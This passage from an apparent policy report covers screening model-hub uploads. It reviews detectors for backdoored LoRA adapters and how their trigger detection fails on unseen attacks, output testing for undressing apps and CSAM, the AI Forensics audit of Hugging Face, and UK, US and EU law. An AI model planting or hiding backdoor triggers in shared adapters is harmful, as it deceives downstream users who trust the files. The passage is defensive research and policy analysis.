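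The Z-PEFT detector was first tested on new adapters made in the same ways as its training examples, and then on one kind of adapter that had been left out of its training.

| What was missing from training | Z-PEFT's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks on news classifiers (average) | 0.943 |
| An attack on instruction-following adapters, called Alpaca | 0.635 |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training | 0.263 |

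The four attacks on news classifiers use different kinds of trigger, such as an inserted sentence or a particular writing style. The drop in AUROC from 0.999 to 0.943 could matter a great deal to a hub. If the scores of clean and backdoored adapters followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 would catch about 97% of backdoored adapters at a false-positive rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.943 would catch only about 46%. These figures are only a rough guide because real scores may not follow bell curves.

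Z-PEFT did worse than guessing on AdaLoRA adapters, usually rating clean ones as more suspicious than backdoored ones. When its training set included some AdaLoRA adapters, it classified others perfectly. A hub can fix this sort of failure by training the detector on examples of each common adapter type, but it won't have examples of attacks that nobody has discovered.

On the four news attacks, PEFTGuard averaged 0.840 when tested on an attack it had not been trained on. Pitzalis and colleagues limited its training to 24 hours because it needs far more computation, so it might do better with more training time.

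The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.468, slightly worse than chance. It did little better when trained and tested on the same attack, with AUROCs of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the four attacks, so new attacks don't fully explain the poor result. Pitzalis and colleagues used the five-number version, and the 20-number version may do better. Still, the method was 97% accurate on its creators' adapters but could hardly distinguish clean from backdoored ones in someone else's collection.

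Z-PEFT's results suggest that Lelle's failure on the 7B model isn't inevitable for large models. Against familiar attacks, Z-PEFT scored at least 0.998 on models with 7 and 13 billion weights. It uses thousands of numbers per adapter and learns from many labeled examples, whereas Lelle used one number at a time and four clean adapters.

### Checking each prompt while the model runs

Unlike a hub screening uploads, a company that runs other people's adapters can wait for a trigger to appear in a prompt. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks every prompt as the model reads it and rejects those that seem to set off a backdoor, without determining whether the adapter itself is malicious.

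In a LoRA, the matrix A first reduces a layer's input to a few numbers. Obidov and colleagues found that a trigger tends to make these numbers unusually large at a small number of tokens. They score each prompt with the formula

s = M ln(1 + M/m)

where M is the largest response to any token in the prompt and m is the average response. If four tokens produce responses of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the score is about 0.7. If they produce 1, 1, 9 and 1, M is 9 and m is 3, so the score rises to about 12.5. Four responses of 9 would score only 6.2, because the formula rewards a spike over a generally high level.

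Before using an adapter, the company runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and finds the 5% of places where the score varies least, because a spike is easiest to notice there. In a test on 75 backdoored adapters, monitoring only those places caught 98.5% of the prompts containing triggers, while monitoring every place caught 81%. Each check took about 30 milliseconds.

The method also rejected 3.4% of ordinary prompts. Obidov and colleagues had chosen a threshold that should reject about 1 in 1,000 if the scores followed a bell curve, so the actual rate was about 34 times that. A 3.4% rejection rate might be acceptable for an adapter that someone already distrusts, but it would be a nuisance if the method were used on every adapter.

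Someone who downloads an adapter can use LoRAScan too, since it needs only access to the model's internal numbers. A hub can't use it to screen uploads, because the hub would have to supply the trigger. A hub that also runs models for its users could use it to protect them, but not people who download the file and run it elsewhere.

Another option is to repair a suspicious adapter. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) brings the directions of an adapter's changes closer to those of the base model, which weakens the backdoor while mostly preserving normal performance. Making the patch takes under 20 seconds. A cautious user could apply it without first proving that the adapter has a backdoor.

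### From laboratory backdoors to real uploads

Researchers made the backdoored adapters in all of these tests themselves or took them from collections that other researchers had made. None of the tests used a backdoored adapter that somebody had found on a hub. Researchers need to know which adapters have backdoors, but because of this choice, a figure like 100% or 98.5% doesn't measure the share of malicious uploads a hub would catch.

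Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. If a detector fails on a second research collection, a different rank or a larger base model, there is little reason to trust it on uploads from thousands of strangers. A success might depend on something the researchers' adapters share, such as a short trigger or a single training recipe. The same caution applies to the tests of hidden triggers in image adapters, which all used one general technique.

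The clean adapters are just as important and easier to improve. People on a hub use many training programs, merge adapters and train on strange collections of text. Some also plant harmless triggers to prove ownership. A research team could download several thousand language-model adapters from a hub, run a detector on them and count the flags. If real backdoors are rare, nearly all the flags would be false alarms, so the count would give a good estimate of the false-positive rate without anyone finding a real backdoor. Moderators could investigate the highest-scoring files in case some are malicious.

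Recall is harder to measure because, as with CSAM adapters, a sample of files that somebody has already found would be biased. A reasonable substitute is to have several independent teams build backdoored adapters using methods they choose, and mix them with real uploads. The detector's developers shouldn't see these adapters before the test.

Until someone runs such tests, I wouldn't let a hub automatically delete adapters based on a weight score. A high score could justify running more test prompts or warning people before they download the file. Hubs also shouldn't label low-scoring adapters "safe", because users might then skip their own checks.

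## Running a model and inspecting its output, and what the law allows

The most direct way to learn what an image model can produce is to run it and look at the pictures. A watchdog group did this with image-editing models on Hugging Face in 2026, and Civitai has looked into doing it with uploads. Cost and incomplete coverage are the main obstacles to testing for most harmful images, but testing for CSAM can itself be a crime.

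### How an output test works

The tester writes a fixed list of prompts and generates several pictures from each. An image classifier scores every picture, and a person reviews any model that produces enough high-scoring pictures.

If a model produces banned content in a test, that is strong evidence that it is harmful, but a test that finds none is much weaker evidence that it is safe. If an adapter produces harmful pictures 2% of the time on the tester's prompts, the chance that n pictures include none is 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for 50 pictures and 1.8% for 200. But if the adapter needs a trigger word that isn't in those prompts, generating more pictures may not reveal the harm. According to Portnoff and Simpson, Civitai told Thorn that some harmful behavior appears only with certain prompts, which it may learn about from user reports.

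Generating more pictures also gives the classifier more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, a harmless adapter will average two flags in 200 pictures. A hub could wait for eight flags before sending an adapter to a reviewer, which would limit mistaken referrals to about one harmless adapter in 1,000. But the test would then catch the adapter in the first example only about a quarter of the time, even if the classifier recognized every harmful picture. Real errors also tend to cluster. If an adapter depicts an adult who looks young, an age classifier might misjudge one picture after another.

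### The audit of Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets users publish small web apps, called Spaces, where visitors can run a model from a browser without installing anything. It hosted 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, when AI Forensics published its audit.

The researchers identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked most relevant on June 25. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plainly worded request to undress that person. Seven of the top nine complied. The researchers did not try to get around refusals, so the other two might have complied with a different request.

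They also looked for safeguards in the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. A language model read the source code of those that produce images or video, nearly 500 according to Hassan. Only 3% showed signs of checking their output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. The language model only read the code, so it could have missed a filter built into a model or run by an outside service. The seven models that complied suggest that built-in filters weren't stopping much.

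In the last part of the audit, AI Forensics ran its own image-editing Spaces for a week and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces returned an error message instead of a picture for every request. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

The 73% isn't necessarily a lower bound, although AI Forensics calls it one because it didn't advertise the Spaces as tools for sexual content. The researchers deliberately recorded nothing that could identify users, so a few people may have sent many of the requests, and someone who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again. Still, the experiment shows that people bring requests for sexual content to ordinary-looking image editors, which is a good reason to test those editors.

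### An automatic test for undressing apps

In August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that does this testing by machine. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain how it works (NCII stands for nonconsensual intimate imagery). A nude picture alone isn't enough to flag an app, because it might show an invented person. The program therefore also checks whether the face in the output still matches the face in the input. Here is an invented example in which both scores have to exceed 0.5:

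| What the app returned | Sexual-content score | Face similarity | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photograph with a new background | 0.02 | 0.95 | No |
| A nude picture of somebody else | 0.93 | 0.12 | No |
| A nude picture of the person in the input | 0.95 | 0.88 | Yes |

Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that the similarity threshold is arbitrary and that a nudity detector can miss pictures that sexualize a clothed person. The program also can't test an app that makes pictures of a celebrity without an input photograph, because it has no face to compare. They point out that 96% of the NCII requests to their own Space involved people who weren't public figures. But this limitation would matter much more for adapters, many of which are made to reproduce one person from a text prompt. To test those, a hub would need reference photographs of the person.

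A prototype by Bouchaud and Faddoul shows that Spaces can be tested automatically, although some critics of the audit had argued that nobody can moderate them because they contain arbitrary code written by users. They reply that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit that gives almost every app a standard way for other programs to connect to it. The prototype used this connection to find multiple Spaces that could undress people. Bouchaud and Faddoul don't say how many, and they give no recall or false-positive rate, so it's unclear how many mistakes moderators would have to sort out.

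### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face's known response comes from press reports that Hassan cited in July. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, and what had stopped it. It is unclear whether Hugging Face replied.

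Even if Hugging Face is right about filtering, it could still test apps by sending each one a few pictures and examining what comes back. This is easier than filtering every request, which would require putting a working filter into software that many outside developers wrote. Developers can change an app after it passes, so the hub would have to repeat the test from time to time.

Civitai says it filters prompts and outputs for the models it runs on its own servers. Between April 2024 and April 2025, it detected 338,292 prompts seeking sexually exploitative material involving children and 191 generated images that were CSAM. Its task was easier, though, because it runs the generation service itself.

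Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and Pharos, a French police service for reporting illegal content, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. Enforcement problems also extend beyond sexual images. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others.

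### From hosted apps to downloaded adapters

The developer of a Space has already chosen the model, any adapters, the settings and the filters, so an auditor can test exactly what a visitor would use. But someone who tests an adapter has to choose the base model, the adapter's strength and the prompts, and people who download it may choose differently.

The audit's figures therefore describe popular apps and the general models behind them. They don't measure what share of the adapters on Hugging Face would produce sexual images of real people, or how often people use adapters for this on their own computers. Removing an app leaves the underlying files available to download. Transformer found dozens of downloadable models on the site explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, and a test of the site's leading image-editing apps could miss all of them.

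Hubs are still a good place to test such files, because many of them pass through a few sites. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) estimates that thousands of people modify models and millions use them, but only tens of platforms distribute them. It also finds that a disproportionate share of sexual AI video comes from a few models, whose modified versions spread largely through a small number of sites, including Civitai.

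### Civitai's plan to test uploads

Civitai told Thorn that it had done early research on testing models automatically. A dedicated cluster of GPUs, the processors that run AI models, would generate pictures from predefined prompts, and software would check the results. Civitai said hardware limits prevented it from doing this at full scale, but it expected to launch a trial later in 2025. At the time, it was not testing new uploads or models already on the site. There is no later progress report from Thorn, so it is unclear whether the trial began.

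For a rough estimate of the hardware needed, suppose a hub receives 100,000 image adapters a month, generates 200 pictures with each and needs five seconds per picture. That comes to 20 million pictures and 100 million seconds of computing, or about 39 GPUs running nonstop. A large company could afford this, and it would take less computing than Gaussian probing with 512 probes. For video, if each clip took three minutes, the same test would need about 1,400 GPUs. A hub would also have to test the models it already hosts.

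The classifier may be a bigger obstacle than the hardware. Civitai reported that its detectors, which look for minors and explicit content in pictures generated on its servers, were 75% to 80% accurate. At that rate they would mislabel 40 to 50 of an adapter's 200 test pictures. Accuracy might differ on test pictures, and the reported figure doesn't separate missed pictures from false alarms. But a hub that relied on such detectors would need many reviewers, who would have to look at disturbing pictures the hub itself had generated.

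When a test reveals a problem, the hub has options other than deleting the model. Civitai says it offers some models only on its own servers, where it can apply filters. It also uses a small add-on that suppresses a chosen concept in a model. As of 2025, it had applied the add-on to the models on its servers and was trying to extend it to every Stable Diffusion 1.5 model on the site, including downloadable ones. Someone who downloads a model may be able to undo this change, so the protection is more dependable on the hub's servers.

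### When adapters are combined

Users often load several adapters at once, and a hub can't test every combination. 100,000 adapters for one base model make about 5 billion pairs, and testing each with a single picture would take the same 39 GPUs roughly 20 years. Two adapters can each pass a test and still produce banned pictures together, because image models can combine things they learned separately, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues showed.

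A hub that runs models for its users could test the adapter combinations they choose most often. It could also test merged models, since each is a single file. But if two harmless adapters produce illegal pictures only when someone combines them, banning either one is hard to justify. The hub would have to detect the prompt or the picture, and it can't do that when the model runs on a user's own computer.

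### Why testing for CSAM is different

Someone testing an undressing app can use an image of an AI-generated person instead of a real one. Testers can't do the same for CSAM, because UK law also bans AI-generated CSAM. Developers and child-protection groups in the UK therefore can't test directly whether a model produces it, according to AISI. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025, a speaker warned that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

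Careful prompts reduce the risk of generating illegal images but don't remove it, because an adapter trained on abuse images may produce them even when the tester doesn't ask for anything illegal. The risk is greatest for the adapters that a hub most needs to find, so tests that produce no images are especially useful here.

### The new UK law

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on April 29, 2026. It creates an offense covering models made to produce CSAM and a way to authorize people to test models, but the two parts have different timetables.

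| Part of the Act | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 72 to 74 | Make it a crime to make, possess or supply a CSAM image generator | No start date in the official text in August 2026 |
| Sections 111 and 112 | Let a minister create a legal defense for authorized testers | In force since June 29, 2026 |
| Regulations under section 111 | Would create the defense and could set its conditions | Apparently not made yet |

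Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a minister has to set the start date for section 72, which covers England and Wales, so the section may have come into force since August. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own versions, which authorities there will bring into force.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies to any "thing" made or adapted for creating, or helping to create, sexual abuse images of children. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it seems to cover an adapter file. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In a factsheet on the Act published in May, the government confirms that models optimized for CSAM weren't yet illegal in themselves. It also promises that the offense won't criminalize AI developers, because it is aimed at people who optimize models for this purpose.

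An output test can't settle whether a file falls under this offense, because it shows what a model can produce, while the offense depends on what somebody made or adapted the model to do. A general base model could fail the test and still be legal. For an adapter, investigators might need other evidence of its purpose, such as its training images or how its maker advertised it.

Hubs have some protection, because an internet service doesn't commit the offense by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. A match with a verified hash would probably count as knowledge. It is less clear whether a high classifier score would. A separate defense protects people who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they had, and a high score could easily give them cause. A hub that tests its uploads should therefore be ready to investigate flagged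 files quickly.

This protection doesn't require a hub to look for such models. Another UK law, the Online Safety Act, requires services to find and remove CSAM proactively, but that duty applies to the images themselves.

### Who may test

Section 111 lets the government make regulations that create a defense for people it has authorized to test technology. They could investigate whether somebody built a tool to create illegal material, or whether an ordinary tool can produce it. The defense could cover offenses including making indecent images of children and possessing an image generator, as well as those involving intimate images of adults and extreme pornography. One authorization might therefore allow several kinds of test. The regulations may attach conditions and fees, and may make it a crime to break the conditions.

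The government has had the power to write these regulations since June, but they won't protect anyone until it does. AISI expects the government to authorize only a few organizations, such as AI developers and charities. AISI is working with the Home Office on rules to prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect their well-being. A typical hub may therefore have to send suspicious files to an authorized tester, if the rules allow that, instead of testing them itself.

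Section 72 has its own defense for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. That might help a hub that keeps a banned adapter to build a detector. But the defense applies only to the offense of having or supplying the generator, so a hub that ran the adapter and produced an abuse image would need a different defense for the image.

### What AISI and Thorn ask of hubs

In December 2025, AISI and Thorn published *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention*, a guide to preventing AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse. According to Thorn (2025), it builds on Thorn's earlier Safety by Design principles and covers a model's whole life cycle, from training to hosting and moderation.

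According to AISI's summary, the guide suggests that sites hosting models monitor for misuse, control who has access to models and have a process for responding to problems they find. The guide is also meant to help companies decide what to do with the results of the tests that the new law will allow. It lists reliably detecting CSAM in model outputs as an unsolved technical problem, which fits Civitai's experience with its detectors.

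The guide is voluntary. In January 2026, the government was asked in a written parliamentary question whether it would make the guide mandatory for all AI developers. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that "no option is off the table" but made no commitment, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Narayan added that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are best known for developing models, had signed up to the principles of earlier versions. AISI warns that checking base models before release can't fully prevent misuse because people go on to adapt them, and many of the adapted versions appear on hubs.

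### The United States and the European Union

US researchers face similar restrictions on handling CSAM, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues describe, and the US appears to have no federal program like the UK's for authorizing testers. US companies must report CSAM they know about to NCMEC, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it. The law also mainly covers images, so the status of an adapter that contains none is less clear than under the new UK offense. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but it sets no similar deadline for removing the model that made them.

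The European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" systems on June 16, 2026, as part of a package of changes to the EU's AI Act. According to AI Forensics, the ban covers systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, systems without reasonable safeguards against doing so, and AI-generated CSAM. The ban was due to apply from December 2, 2026, but in July it still needed formal approval from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments.

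AI Forensics describes the ban as aimed at the companies that develop these systems and the people who use them, so it may not bind a site that only stores model files. An adapter may not count as a system, because it does nothing without a base model. A working undressing app is much closer to what the ban describes. If regulators decided that a hub running such apps on its own servers was responsible for them, the hub would have a strong reason to test them. It can do that lawfully with pictures of people who don't exist.
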